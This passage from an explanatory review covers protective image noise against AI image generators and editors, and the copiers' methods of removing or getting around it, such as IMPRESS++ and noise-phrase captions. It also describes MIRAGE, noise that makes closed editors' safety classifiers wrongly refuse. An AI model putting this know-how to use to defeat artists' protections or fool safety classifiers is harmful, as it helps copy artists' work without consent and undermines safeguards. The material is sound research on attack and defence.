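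EditorClean also worked when used to clean training photos before DreamBooth training, in a test on 19 everyday subjects. A classifier recognized the intended subject in 35% of generated pictures when the training photos carried Mist's noise and in 24% when they carried PhotoGuard's. After cleaning, both figures rose to 61%, slightly above the 59% for unprotected photos.

### Noise recomputed for a diffusion transformer

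All this noise targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net model from 2022, so noise made for a modern generator might survive redrawing by another modern generator.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by recomputing PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist for Step1X-Edit, an image editor built on a diffusion transformer. They chose these three because their objectives don't depend on parts found only in a U-Net. When the protected pictures weren't cleaned, the new noise badly distorted Step1X-Edit's edits, with FIDs between 118 and 126.

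JPEG compression and GrIDPure lowered the FIDs to between 75 and 85, and EditorClean lowered them to between 52 and 57. EditorClean is built on FLUX, which also uses a diffusion transformer. The copier therefore only needs a generator that differs enough from the surrogate model, even if both use the same kind of denoiser.

At a score of 52, the edits still differ visibly from edits of the originals. Some of the difference may come from surviving noise, and some from detail that EditorClean changed. Unlike in the main test, the team didn't clean unprotected pictures here, so the two causes can't be separated. The scores also shouldn't be compared with those for Stable Diffusion, because the editors worked differently. The test covered only editing, so it is still unknown whether recomputed noise would spoil training on an artist's work after a different transformer had redrawn it.

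### Attempts to make noise that survives

A defender who knows how the copier will clean the pictures can try to prepare for it. An and colleagues tried this against INSIGHT by adding its objectives to Glaze's search. A program can't photograph the picture at every step, so they used a version of INSIGHT with random noise in place of the photo. The resulting protection was weak even before cleaning. CLIP assigned the right genre to 66% of Van Gogh imitations and 78% of Raphael Kirchner imitations. After cleaning with INSIGHT, these rates rose to 89% and 85%.

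Pleimling and colleagues tried to make noise that survives redrawing, but only for UnGANable and SIREN. For UnGANable, they cleaned the picture with SDXL after each round of the search for noise, so that the next round would take the cleaning into account. They tested this on 17 faces that redrawing had previously exposed, and redrawing still exposed 14. For SIREN, they used FLUX in the same way, and redrawing reduced detection of SIREN's mark from 99% to zero.

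In both cases the search stopped making progress, perhaps partly because cleaning the picture after every round also removed much of the noise that round had just added. A search that followed the gradient through the whole redrawing process might do better, but it would face the memory and randomness problems that make DiffPure hard to defend against. The simplest countermeasure failed with two other protections, but nobody in these studies tried either approach with Mist, so the question remains open for art.

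The most promising lead was the VINE watermark, which puts its signal into broad, gradual changes across the picture instead of fine detail. After FLUX redrew the pictures, a detector still found the watermark in 88% of them. A redrawn picture has to keep its broad shapes and colours to be useful, so changes at that scale are harder to remove. But much of VINE's signal was near the picture's edges, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture reduced detection to 7%.

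StyleGuard takes a similar approach by changing the overall statistics of a style, and its changes held up well against upscaling. Neither Pleimling and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested it against redrawing. A watermark can also be weakened much further than a protective perturbation and still work, because a detector built to find a faint signal can do so long after the signal is too weak to change what a generator learns.

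## Negative prompting and other corrections during training and generation

Cleaning often leaves traces of the noise in a picture, and some copiers notice the damage only after training. A copier who has already trained a model can try to steer it away from the damage when generating pictures. A copier who hasn't trained one yet can change the captions so that the model learns the noise separately from the artist's style.

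### Guidance and negative prompts

Stable Diffusion normally generates pictures with classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022. It makes the output follow the prompt more closely. At every step, the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt $P$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. It then combines the two predictions, which Hönig and colleagues write as

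$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,P) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The result equals the prediction for the prompt plus $w$ times the difference between the two predictions. That difference is what the prompt adds, so guidance exaggerates it. Suppose that for one latent value the denoiser predicts 0.8 with the prompt and 0.5 with the empty prompt. At $w = 1$, the program uses $2 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.1$.

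Guidance can worsen the damage from protective noise. In a model fine-tuned on protected pictures, an artist's name in the prompt brings out both the style and whatever the model learned from the noise, and guidance exaggerates both.

A negative prompt is text describing what the generator should steer away from, such as "blurry, low quality". The program uses it in place of the empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,P) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,P_{\text{neg}})$$

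If the denoiser predicts 0.7 for the negative prompt, the result is $1.6 - 0.7 = 0.9$. This prediction is 0.2 higher than the one for the empty prompt, so the final result is 0.2 lower.

This version has no separate control for how hard to steer away. Hönig and colleagues therefore used an existing add-on for Stable Diffusion that introduces a weight $c$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,P) - w\left[(1+c)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,P_{\text{neg}}) - c\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

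| Weight $c$ | Calculation | Result | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 − (0 + 0.5) | 1.1 | Ordinary guidance |
| 0 | 1.6 − (0.7 − 0) | 0.9 | Ordinary negative prompting |
| 1 | 1.6 − (1.4 − 0.5) | 0.7 | Twice the push away |

Hönig and colleagues tuned the weight by hand and chose 0.5, which makes the guidance one and a half times as strong as in ordinary negative prompting.

Too strong a push can leave the result as far off as no push at all. Suppose a model trained on the artist's unprotected work would have given 0.9 in this example. Ordinary guidance is then 0.2 too high, a weight of 0 is right, and a weight of 1 is 0.2 too low. A full latent has thousands of values, and a weight that corrects one may overshoot on another. Hönig and colleagues warn that too much weight can steer the model towards the opposite of the unwanted style, which isn't necessarily the artist's style.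 If the noise taught the model a heavy texture, for example, the opposite might be an unnaturally flat surface.

Steering also can't supply what the model failed to learn. If the noise kept the model from learning how an artist draws hands, a negative prompt might produce a cleaner picture, but the hands would still be wrong.

### Finding a word for the damage

A negative prompt helps only if the denoiser associates it with the damage. If the denoiser had predicted 0.5 for the negative prompt, as it did for the empty prompt, the result would have been 1.1 again.

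This could easily happen with ordinary words. A base model probably learned "low quality" from pictures that were blurry or badly compressed, whereas Mist's noise leads to a repeated pattern and Glaze's to brushwork from another style. Someone whose imitations came out looking like Van Gogh's work could use his name as the negative prompt. But Glaze picks its target style partly at random, and the model may learn a blend of styles that is hard to name.

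Hönig and colleagues found a word for the negative prompt automatically by running textual inversion on the protected pictures. This method teaches a generator a new word without changing its weights. They then used "art by" followed by the new word as the negative prompt, so the copier doesn't need to describe the damage or know which tool the artist used.

Because the protected pictures still contain the artist's work, the new word can capture anything they have in common, including the colours and linework that the copier wants to keep. The negative prompt then steers away from those too. A copier could instead run other people's pictures through the same protection tool and train the word on those. That might work for Mist, which uses one target image for everyone, but Glaze's target differs between artists.

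### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's critique

Hönig and colleagues used the learned word as one part of a larger method, IMPRESS++. It extends IMPRESS, an early cleaning method by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) that relies on a side effect of protective noise. An ordinary picture run through Stable Diffusion without a prompt comes back almost unchanged. A protected picture comes back looking different because its latent partly resembles that of another picture. When Cao's team tried this with a Monet painting that carried Glaze's noise, the result moved towards the target style, Picasso's Cubism.

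A copier can measure this mismatch without having the original. IMPRESS adjusts the protected picture to reduce it, and leaves out the denoiser to save computation:

$$\|x' - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x'))\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\text{LPIPS}(x',\, x_{\text{prot}}) - p,\; 0)$$

Here $x'$ is the adjusted picture, $x_{\text{prot}}$ is the protected one and $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder. The first term measures the mismatch, and the second penalizes visible changes beyond a budget $p$.

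Cao and colleagues tested IMPRESS on their own reimplementation of Glaze, with 24 training pictures per artist. They counted an imitation as successful if a classifier included the artist's genre in its top three guesses. With CLIP as the classifier, the success rate was 91% for unprotected pictures, 42% for protected ones and 87% after IMPRESS. A second classifier gave 95%, 43% and 82%. With the second classifier, the success rate was 68% both after heavy JPEG compression and after shrinking the pictures and enlarging them again. For edits of photos protected with PhotoGuard, IMPRESS did about as well as JPEG compression.

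The team also tried to strengthen Glaze by adding the mismatch to its search, so that protected pictures would stay the same after encoding and decoding. The best version held the imitation rate to 41%, but IMPRESS raised it to 82%. When the team gave the new term a very large weight, the protection failed even without cleaning, with a rate of 77%. The two aims conflict because Glaze moves the picture's latent towards another style, while the new term favours a latent that decodes to the picture itself.

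In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and other members of the Glaze team (2023) ran the IMPRESS code on Glaze-protected work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, and found obvious flaws in the resulting imitations. They argued that the original tests had favoured IMPRESS by using painters such as Monet, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned.

Imitations of Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters whose paintings have smooth surfaces, had similar flaws. Shan and colleagues suggest that IMPRESS works poorly on such paintings because it has to recover the smooth surface very precisely. IMPRESS also blurred the texture of unprotected pictures. The evidence for these findings is sample images, without scores or ratings.

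The team's objection to the scores in the IMPRESS study doesn't depend on those samples. CLIP can recognize a badly damaged Cubist painting as Cubism, so a high genre score doesn't show that an imitation is good. In the original Glaze study, Shan and colleagues had already said that CLIP couldn't measure low quality and used it only to supplement artists' ratings. They stopped using it as a measure of success in October 2023. The same objection applies to the genre scores for INSIGHT, FLUX and EditorClean in the previous section.

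### IMPRESS++ in the user study

IMPRESS++ intervenes both before training and during generation:

1. The copier adds Gaussian noise to the protected pictures and then adjusts them much as IMPRESS does.
2. The copier fine-tunes a model on the adjusted pictures.
3. The copier generates new pictures, using the learned word as a negative prompt.
4. The copier cleans each generated picture with DiffPure, using Stable Diffusion 2.1.

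The table gives its results in the user study by Hönig and colleagues. As before, a higher figure means a better imitation, and 50% means no visible protection.

| Protection | Quality, naive mimicry | Quality, IMPRESS++ | Style, naive mimicry | Style, IMPRESS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 32.2% | 21.8% | 28.6% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 35.4% | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 37.4% | 19.4% | 31.6% |

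IMPRESS++ improved the quality of the imitations for all three tools. It also improved the style match for Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, but the match for Glaze fell by three points, a difference small enough to be chance.

Averaging the study's scores for individual artists by group shows that the fall came from the contemporary artists. Their style rate with Glaze dropped from 27% to 20%, while the historical artists' rate rose slightly, from 34% to 36%. Most of the drop came from one contemporary artist, whose rate went from 56% to 32%. Quality improved for both groups, from 14% to 27% for contemporary artists and from 30% to 44% for historical ones.

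This somewhat supports the Glaze team's claim that IMPRESS works less well on living artists, at least for style. The quality figures support it less, because the gap between the groups already existed under naive mimicry and hardly changed.

The negative prompt may have weakened the style match. Mist's noise adds a strong pattern that is easy to capture in a new word, while Glaze's noise is subtler and could leave more of the artist's style in the word. DiffPure, which redraws the finished picture, could also remove details of the style. The study didn't have people rate the steps separately.

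Only sample images show the separate effect of negative prompting. Hönig and colleagues found that it made the pictures more consistent than IMPRESS alone did, and that the final cleaning then reduced visible flaws. To measure the effect of negative prompting, someone could generate pictures from one trained model with the same starting noise, changing only the negative prompt. They would need to repeat this with a model trained on unprotected art, since a negative prompt might improve those pictures too.

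### Separating the noise from the subject

A copier can also intervene earlier, through the training captions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, a later version of the shortcut-learning study, developed a remedy based on their account of why the noise works. If the model attaches the noise to the rare word that stands for the subject, the copier can give the noise a phrase of its own. For portraits, the procedure is as follows:

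1. The copier cleans the photos with CodeFormer, a program that restores faces, then shrinks them and enlarges them with an upscaler.
2. During DreamBooth training, the captions of the person's photos end in "with t@j noisy pattern". DreamBooth also trains on generic pictures of people, and their captions end in "without t@j noisy pattern".
3. When generating pictures, the copier adds "without t@j noisy pattern" to the prompt and uses "noisy, abstract, pattern, low quality" as a negative prompt.

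The generic pictures matter because the captions of the person's photos always contain both the rare word "sks" and the noise phrase. From those photos alone, the model could associate the noise with either one. The generic pictures have no noise, so they give the model examples of what "without" means. Because training links the ordinary words "noisy" and "pattern" to the noise, it may also make them more useful in the negative prompt.

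Liu and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on photos of four people, protected with a noise budget of 11/255. They averaged a score for likeness and one for image quality, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows the results when they removed parts of the method.

| Cleaning before training | Separate noise phrase | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | −0.35 |
| CodeFormer and upscaler | No | −0.09 |
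| None | Yes | 0.10 |
| Upscaler | Yes | 0.23 |
| CodeFormer | Yes | 0.34 |
| CodeFormer and upscaler | Yes | 0.39 |

The noise phrase on its own helped more than both cleaning programs together. But in another experiment in the same study, adding the phrase to both cleaning programs lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.10. When the team then computed new noise to defeat the cleaning, the score was −0.01 without the phrase and 0.08 with it. The phrase therefore made the method less sensitive to the new noise, but the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether it helps when the cleaning works. Four people may be too few to settle this.

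The wording also made a large difference. Of four phrases, "t@j noisy pattern" scored 0.34, "xjy image imperfection" −0.13, "xjy visual interference" −0.16 and "bhi noisy perturbation" −0.61. Liu and colleagues think rare or abstract words hold the noise better than common descriptions do. Their examples don't show this clearly, because all four phrases contain a rare word, and the worst is close in meaning to the best. A copier would probably have to find a good phrase by trial and error.

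With the full method, photos protected with Anti-DreamBooth gave better portraits than clean photos did under ordinary training. Likeness was 0.09 compared with −0.13, and quality was 0.62 compared with 0.15. Clean photos also improved with the full method, to 0.14 for likeness and 0.54 for quality, so much of the gain comes from restoring faces and asking for better pictures. Against that fairer baseline, little of the protection seems to have remained.

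None of these tests isolates the negative prompt, and all the measurements were made on faces. Liu and colleagues cleaned some paintings as visual examples and expect the approach to extend to art, but the separation is harder with a painting because brushwork may not differ from a noisy pattern as clearly as a face does. The model could associate the phrase with some of the brushwork, and "without" would then remove that brushwork from the imitations. CodeFormer would also be of little use for landscapes, because it was trained on faces.

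### Generators without ordinary negative prompts

Some newer generators don't accept negative prompts in the usual way, as Pleimling and colleagues found when they used FLUX.1 as a cleaning tool. They used a downloadable version that its developers had trained to imitate the result of guidance in a single run of the denoiser, so there is no empty-prompt prediction for a negative prompt to replace. A copier could still run the denoiser a second time with an unwanted prompt and subtract the result, but this takes about twice the computation, and the model wasn't trained for it. The captions that Liu and colleagues propose don't depend on guidance, so a copier could try them when fine-tuning FLUX.1.

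A missing negative prompt matters less for cleaning images. Pleimling and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3 with pairs of instructions, such as "Denoise the image" with "Add noise to the image" as the negative prompt. FLUX.1 received only the positive instruction, yet the two models removed the PRC watermark equally well. The positive instruction did help FLUX.1, which left the watermark detectable in 26% of pictures with it and 42% without any prompt or guidance. After cleaning the images, a copier who wants negative prompts can still train and generate with an older version of Stable Diffusion.

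## Protective noise designed for newer image editors

Captions and negative prompts matter only when a copier trains a model on an artist's images. Recent image editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 and Step1X-Edit don't need this extra training. A copier can upload one drawing of a knight, ask for the same knight in a snowy forest, and get a new picture within seconds or minutes.

### How an editor copies from one picture

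These editors are built on diffusion transformers, which turn pictures and text into tokens, lists of numbers that each stand for a small patch of a picture or a piece of text. In FLUX.1 Kontext, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes 1,024 tokens, one for each 16-by-16-pixel patch. The program joins the tokens for the instruction, the reference picture, and the canvas (the new picture in progress) into one sequence. The canvas starts as pure noise and changes at every step, while the editor can use the reference throughout.

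Information moves between the groups through attention. For each canvas token, the model compares it with every token in the sequence, assigns each of those a weight, and updates the canvas token with a mix of their contents in proportion to the weights, which add up to 1. Suppose that for the canvas token at the knight's left eye, the model assigns the reference a total weight of 0.4, nearly all of it to the reference patch that shows the left eye. The new eye will then look much like the old one.

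Some slightly older systems use a separate image encoder to summarize the reference, and pass the summary to the denoiser through extra cross-attention layers. IP-Adapter uses CLIP as the encoder for general pictures, while IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID use face recognition networks.

Neither design changes the model's weights, which is a problem for protections aimed at fine-tuning. Tools such as Anti-DreamBooth rely on fine-tuning to teach the model a false link between the noise and a word, and no such training happens when an editor uses a picture only as input.

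Jia and colleagues tested Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and two related tools against FaceID and InstantID. The face encoders produced almost the same output for the protected photos as for the originals, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. The generated portraits' likeness to the real person scored about 0.4 with FaceID and 0.6 with InstantID.

DLADiff therefore adds a second layer of noise to the one against fine-tuning. Because the face encoder never changes, finding this noise is an ordinary adversarial-example problem. The search for this noise lowers the similarity between the protected and original face, measured by several face encoders at once. It also slightly varies how the face is cropped and aligned, since the noise can shift the points used for alignment. With this layer, likeness fell to about 0.04 for FaceID and 0.05 for InstantID.

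That is a large effect, but it required a noise budget of 11/255 for the second layer in addition to 7/255 for the first. The tests covered only faces and only editors with a separate face encoder. Such an encoder has nothing to recognize in a landscape, and an editor like FLUX.1 Kontext doesn't use one.

### Older noise can make an edit follow the prompt better

Some older tools, including PhotoGuard, were designed to protect images from editing. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* that the noise these tools add often helped the person doing the editing. They edited protected and unprotected pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used two automatic scores to measure how well each result matched the prompt. The table shows how often the edit of the protected picture matched the prompt at least as well as the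 edit of the original.

| Protection | Edit | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Photo, prompt close to the original caption | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard | Photo, prompt unrelated to the original | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard | Photo into a famous art style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist | Painting into an unrelated style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze | Painting into an unrelated style | 54% | 57% |

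If the noise made no difference, the figures should be near 50%, or a little higher because ties count. The effect is therefore clear for PhotoGuard on photos and small for Mist and Glaze on paintings.

Tang and colleagues attribute the protected images' closer match with the prompt to the way a diffusion model edits. The model replaces whatever it treats as noise with new content that fits the prompt. A protected picture has a noisier latent, so the prompt controls more of the result. Plain Gaussian noise also improved the match with the prompt in all their photo tests, which supports this explanation.

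The scores show that the noise failed to ruin the output, but they don't measure how much of the original was still in it. An editor that ignored the reference and drew the prompt from scratch would score very well, so a good match with the prompt doesn't mean that the copier got what they wanted.

*PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) measured how similar edited pictures were to the originals. It tested faces, artworks and objects with InstructPix2Pix, an early editor that follows written instructions. At a noise budget of 12/255, the average similarity was 0.73 for unprotected pictures, 0.47 with Mist, 0.45 with PhotoGuard and 0.27 with AdvDM. The two studies used different editors, but their results are consistent. The noise weakens the link to the original picture, while the output still follows the prompt. This is useful to someone who doesn't want their face in a fake photo, but it does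 less for an artist if the copier is happy with any good picture that fits the prompt.

### DeContext: less attention to the reference

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, tried to cut that link in FLUX.1 Kontext. They first used the AdvDM approach of raising the denoiser's prediction error. The edits were slightly blurred and oddly lit, but the person was still easy to recognize. They then removed the attention from the canvas to the reference while the model was running. The person disappeared from the result, which now depended only on the text.

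DeContext looks for noise that has the same effect without access to the copier's machine. It minimizes the average share of attention that the canvas gives the reference:

$$r = \underset{\text{canvas tokens } i}{\text{average}}\;\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{reference}} w_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight from canvas token $i$ to reference token $j$. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, and the average also includes all of these computations in every layer the search targets.

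The defender doesn't know what edit the copier will ask for, so each of the 800 rounds uses an instruction drawn at random from a list of 60, such as "Add a hat to this person". The search covers only 26 of the model's 57 layers and the first few denoising steps, when the reference image has the most influence. The choice of layers matters a lot, since the edited face's likeness to the original was 0.13 when these 26 were attacked but 0.52 with a different group of 19.

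In DeContext's main test, on celebrity portraits, likeness fell from 0.79 to 0.12. Every output still contained a detectable face, so the copier gets a clean portrait of somebody else. DeContext did about as well on Step1X-Edit, where likeness fell from 0.62 to 0.13. It also worked on pictures of objects.

The method did worse when the instruction changed the whole scene. In one example, the prompt was for a mountain hike with a new pose, a backpack and snowy peaks, and the protected person remained recognizable. Shen and colleagues think the editor's attention to the reference was already low, so the noise had little to remove. They leave developing noise that works on unknown editors to future work.

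### VETO: attention spread too thin to be useful

In Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, the noise does not try to turn the editor away from the reference. It makes the editor look everywhere in the reference at once, so that it can't pick out any detail. The measure is entropy, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens:

$$H(A) = -\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

VETO maximizes the sum of this quantity for attention from the canvas to the reference and from the reference to the canvas.

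In an example with a four-token reference, the canvas token for the knight's eye gives the correct patch a weight of 0.37 and the other three 0.01 each, for an entropy of about 0.51. If noise like DeContext's cut every weight to a tenth, the reference would have much less influence, but 92.5% of what remained would still come from the correct patch. VETO instead pushes the weights toward 0.1 each, where the entropy is 0.92. The reference then keeps its full share of 0.4, but the eye receives an equal blend of all four patches.

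Entropy also rises, up to a point, as the reference's total share increases. Grebe and colleagues tested spread and share separately. Rewarding only an even spread raised the rate of successful edits on FLUX.2 by 7 percentage points, and aiming for a smaller share, as DeContext does, raised it by 5.

VETO also imitates an edit during the search using an empty instruction, rather than a list of guesses as DeContext does. Its canvas is a noisy copy of the protected picture instead of pure noise, so it looks more like the canvas partway through a real edit. Protecting a picture for FLUX.2 took about 70 seconds on a data-centre processor.

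The team built a set of 300 editing tasks on AI-generated pictures. Half change something within the original scene, and half move the subject into a new one. An AI judge counted an edit as successful only if it carried out the request, kept the subject's identity and had no damage that made it unusable. All the noise in the table was computed for FLUX.2, and each method uses the noise budget that best balanced protection against visible change. LPIPS measures visible change, where 0 means no change.

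| Protection | Budget | Success, same scene | Success, new scene | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79% | 83% | 0 |
| PhotoGuard | 12/255 | 18% | 6% | 0.22–0.23 |
| EditShield | 8/255 | 6% | 5% | 0.16–0.18 |
| DeContext | 32/255 | 21% | 42% | 0.21–0.23 |
| VETO | 4/255 | 1% | 6% | 0.05–0.06 |

Across all 300 tasks, VETO cut the share of successful edits from 81% to 3.33%. Human judges came to similar conclusions. When the copier tried each edit five times, at least one attempt succeeded for 7.3% of the pictures.

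PhotoGuard did surprisingly well. Its noise had failed on modern editors when researchers computed it on Stable Diffusion, but here the team recomputed it for FLUX.2's own encoder. EditShield, which pushes a picture's latent away from its original position, also did well. Attacking the encoder can evidently still work on FLUX.2, although it takes more visible noise than VETO does.

The comparison puts DeContext at some disadvantage because it ran for 100 rounds instead of its usual 800. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, the full 800 rounds cut the copier's success rate against DeContext from 40% to 7%, but more than doubled the visible change and took over 22 minutes per picture.

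### Other versions of FLUX.2, and a second editor

Many copiers use modified versions of a model. Grebe and colleagues used a compressed version of FLUX.2 for the search, then tested the same protected pictures on four other versions without recomputing the noise.

| Version of FLUX.2 | Success, unprotected | Success, VETO |
|---|---|---|
| Full numerical precision | 77% | 6% |
| Turbo, distilled to run in fewer steps | 77% | 4% |
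| With a LoRA for Berthe Morisot's style | 67% | 1% |
| Klein, a smaller model from the same family | 70% | 4% |

The Klein result is the most encouraging because Klein isn't directly derived from the model used in the search, though all four models belong to the same developer's model family.

FIBO-Edit, an editor from another developer, was harder to disrupt. Noise computed for it at 12/255 reduced successful edits from 58% to 10%. To protect the same picture against both editors, the team averaged the two editors' gradients in every round, after scaling them so that neither dominated. At 12/255, this joint noise reduced successful edits to 1.67% on FLUX.2 and 7.67% on FIBO-Edit. At 8/255, it blocked FLUX.2 equally well, but about 20% of edits on FIBO-Edit still succeeded. The joint noise at 12/255 visibly changed the pictures, with an LPIPS of 0.26, almost five times that of VETO for FLUX.2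 alone.

### Cropping and compression

The 3.33% applies when a copier uses the protected file exactly as the artist saved it. Grebe and colleagues also cropped, resized, rotated and compressed the pictures before editing. The table gives the edit success rate as a share of the rate for unprotected pictures treated the same way, so 100% means no protection remained. For the last two columns, they included random crops, rotations and compression in the search for the noise.

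| Treatment before editing | VETO, 4/255 | VETO trained on changes, 8/255 | VETO trained on changes, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Slight crop | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resizing | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| Slight rotation | 95% | 35% | 11% |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| JPEG, then resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| GrIDPure | 98% | 94% | 53% |
| LPIPS of the protected picture | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

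At 4/255, everything in the table removed nearly all the protection. The crop kept 93% of the picture's width and height, and the JPEG setting was ordinary. Many websites compress and resize uploads automatically, so an artist could lose the protection just by posting the picture.

Stronger noise holds up much better, but artists may not accept it. In the Glaze survey, most artists accepted noise with an LPIPS of 0.05 but not 0.2. If LPIPS scores from the Glaze and VETO studies are comparable, the version of VETO that most artists would post fails after compression. GrIDPure restored about half of the copier's success rate even against the far more visible version at 16/255.

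### Copying as Defense: an editor that returns the original

In *Copying as Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue that drawing attention away from the reference is a mistake. Because the attention weights add up to 1, any weight the reference loses goes to the instruction and the canvas. If a canvas token's weights are 0.3 for the instruction, 0.3 for the canvas and 0.4 for the reference, removing the reference raises the other two to 0.5 each. This makes it easier for the editor to follow the instruction.

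They also object that DeContext minimizes an average over the whole picture. In a close-up portrait, 92% of the tokens mostly showed the person, compared with 31% in a full-body photo, where the face took up 49 of 1,024 tokens. A search can therefore make the average small by working on the background while leaving the face almost untouched.

So they tried the opposite. When they forced every canvas token to put all its attention on the reference in a few early layers of FLUX.1 Kontext, the editor stopped editing and reproduced the reference. Given a black picture, it returned a black picture. Their protection looks for noise that causes this, by minimizing the average over all canvas tokens of

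$$(1 - m_q)^2$$

where $m_q$ is the share of attention that token $q$ gives the reference. Squaring makes the search work hardest on the tokens that are furthest from copying, so a small face can't hide behind a large background. The search also runs only the early layers, which makes each round about twice as fast as DeContext's.

The tests used 20 portraits and 30 full-body pictures, with 15 instructions each and a budget of 12/255. The table shows how often edits succeeded.

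| Editor and pictures | None | PhotoGuard | DeContext | Copying as Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82% | 78% | 21% | 16% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, full-body | 82% | 82% | 25% | 5% |
| FIBO-Edit, portraits | 80% | 82% | 60% | 18% |
| FIBO-Edit, full-body | 82% | 81% | 66% | 56% |

On average, successful edits fell from 81.4% to 24.0%, compared with 43.0% for DeContext. But the method did poorly on full-body pictures with FIBO-Edit, where simply raising the denoiser's error did better, at 48%.

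DeContext did only slightly worse on full-body pictures than on portraits, so the results only weakly support the argument about small faces. Abdel Magid and colleagues also compared reducing and increasing attention in the same early layers. Reducing it left the success rate at 81%, while increasing it cut the rate to 5%. But DeContext's developers had already found that reducing attention works poorly in those layers, so this comparison doesn't show that their method changes attention in the wrong direction.

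PhotoGuard had almost no effect in this study, though it did well in the VETO study at the same budget. The VETO result was on a different editor, FLUX.2, with different search settings. PhotoGuard's noise in this study also had an LPIPS of only 0.12 to 0.15. It is unclear which of these factors mattered most.

No one seems to have compared Copying as Defense directly with VETO. Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test whether Copying as Defense survives cropping, compression or cleaning, and VETO's results give little reason to assume that it would. Like VETO and DeContext, it requires full access to the editor's weights.

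### Closed editors

Outsiders don't have the weights of OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini image models or xAI's Grok Imagine, so they can't run any of these searches on them directly. They could estimate the gradient by sending the service thousands of slightly different pictures, but according to *MIRAGE* this would cost more than 50 dollars for each picture protected. In its tests, older protections had very little success against any of the three companies' editors. This is consistent with the examples in which ChatGPT-4o and Gemini easily edited a protected picture of a kitten.

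MIRAGE's own noise targets the safety check that these services run on an uploaded picture before editing it. The researchers read each company's terms of use and collected examples, in words and pictures, of the content they forbid, such as gore. They then searched for noise that makes a group of open models, including several versions of CLIP and an open moderation model, treat a harmless picture as similar to that content. The search compares the whole picture and smaller patches of it with the forbidden examples. When the noise works, the service refuses to edit the picture, whatever the instruction.

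The protection worked in more than 88% of cases on all three services, even though the researchers had no access to the services' safety checks. Much of the effect survived ordinary image processing. It was weaker when someone copying the picture first cleaned it with an open model, and the researchers call full protection against this an open problem.

The method doesn't stop someone who runs FLUX.2 at home without a safety check, and a company could retrain its check to recognize the noise. A social network or portfolio site that uses a similar classifier might also mistake a harmless painting with this noise for violent or sexual content and hide it, which would matter more to artists than to people protecting private photos.

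### Protecting a character and protecting a style

Nearly all the evidence on newer editors concerns subjects, meaning particular people or objects. DeContext mainly measures whether the face stays the same, and many of VETO's tasks put a person into a new scene. An illustrator's recurring character is also a subject, so these results are relevant to illustrators who fear that someone else will reuse their characters.

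A copier who asks for a lighthouse "in the style of this picture" needs the picture's palette, linework and brush texture, but not the objects in it. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* describes style as an interaction of colour, texture, shape and other features, which a measure of content similarity can't capture. It also describes a technique that transfers style by giving the generator attention data from a style picture while keeping the layout of another. Style can therefore be transferred through attention too, and noise that disrupts attention might block it.

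The three methods might differ in how well they stop an editor from borrowing an artist's style for a new subject. VETO spreads attention evenly, so each canvas token receives an average of the whole reference. The average loses the knight's eye but keeps the overall colour, and StyleGuard is based on earlier findings that averages of this kind carry much of a style. VETO might therefore protect a character better than a palette. DeContext had trouble when the text called for a completely new scene, as a request for a lighthouse does. Copying as Defense looks the most promising for style, because an editor that merely copies its reference can't reuse either the character or the style in a new picture. These are guesses based on how the methods work, and there seems to be no published test of any of them on this kind of request.

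Part of the VETO study used instructions to change a picture's style, and PREEMPT measured whether an edited artwork kept its original style. Neither shows whether a new picture can take on the style of a protected one.

Style is also harder to protect because it appears in all of an artist's work. According to *BlurGuard* (2025), a basic limit of protective noise is that it can't help once an unprotected copy of the picture is public. An artist can protect every picture of a new character before posting it, but an image editor can copy the artist's style from any one older, unprotected picture.

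## What an imperfect protection is worth to an artist

Artists can't take back unprotected pictures they have already posted. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that protected pictures have a similar weakness, because nobody can strengthen the noise in a copy that someone else has already saved. They studied tools that add noise to photos of people to confuse facial recognition, including Fawkes, from the lab that later made Glaze. Hönig and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, applied the argument to art.

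### The second-mover argument

The argument builds on the fact that the artist has to act first:

1. An artist fixes the noise in a picture when posting it, and copies of that version can last for years.
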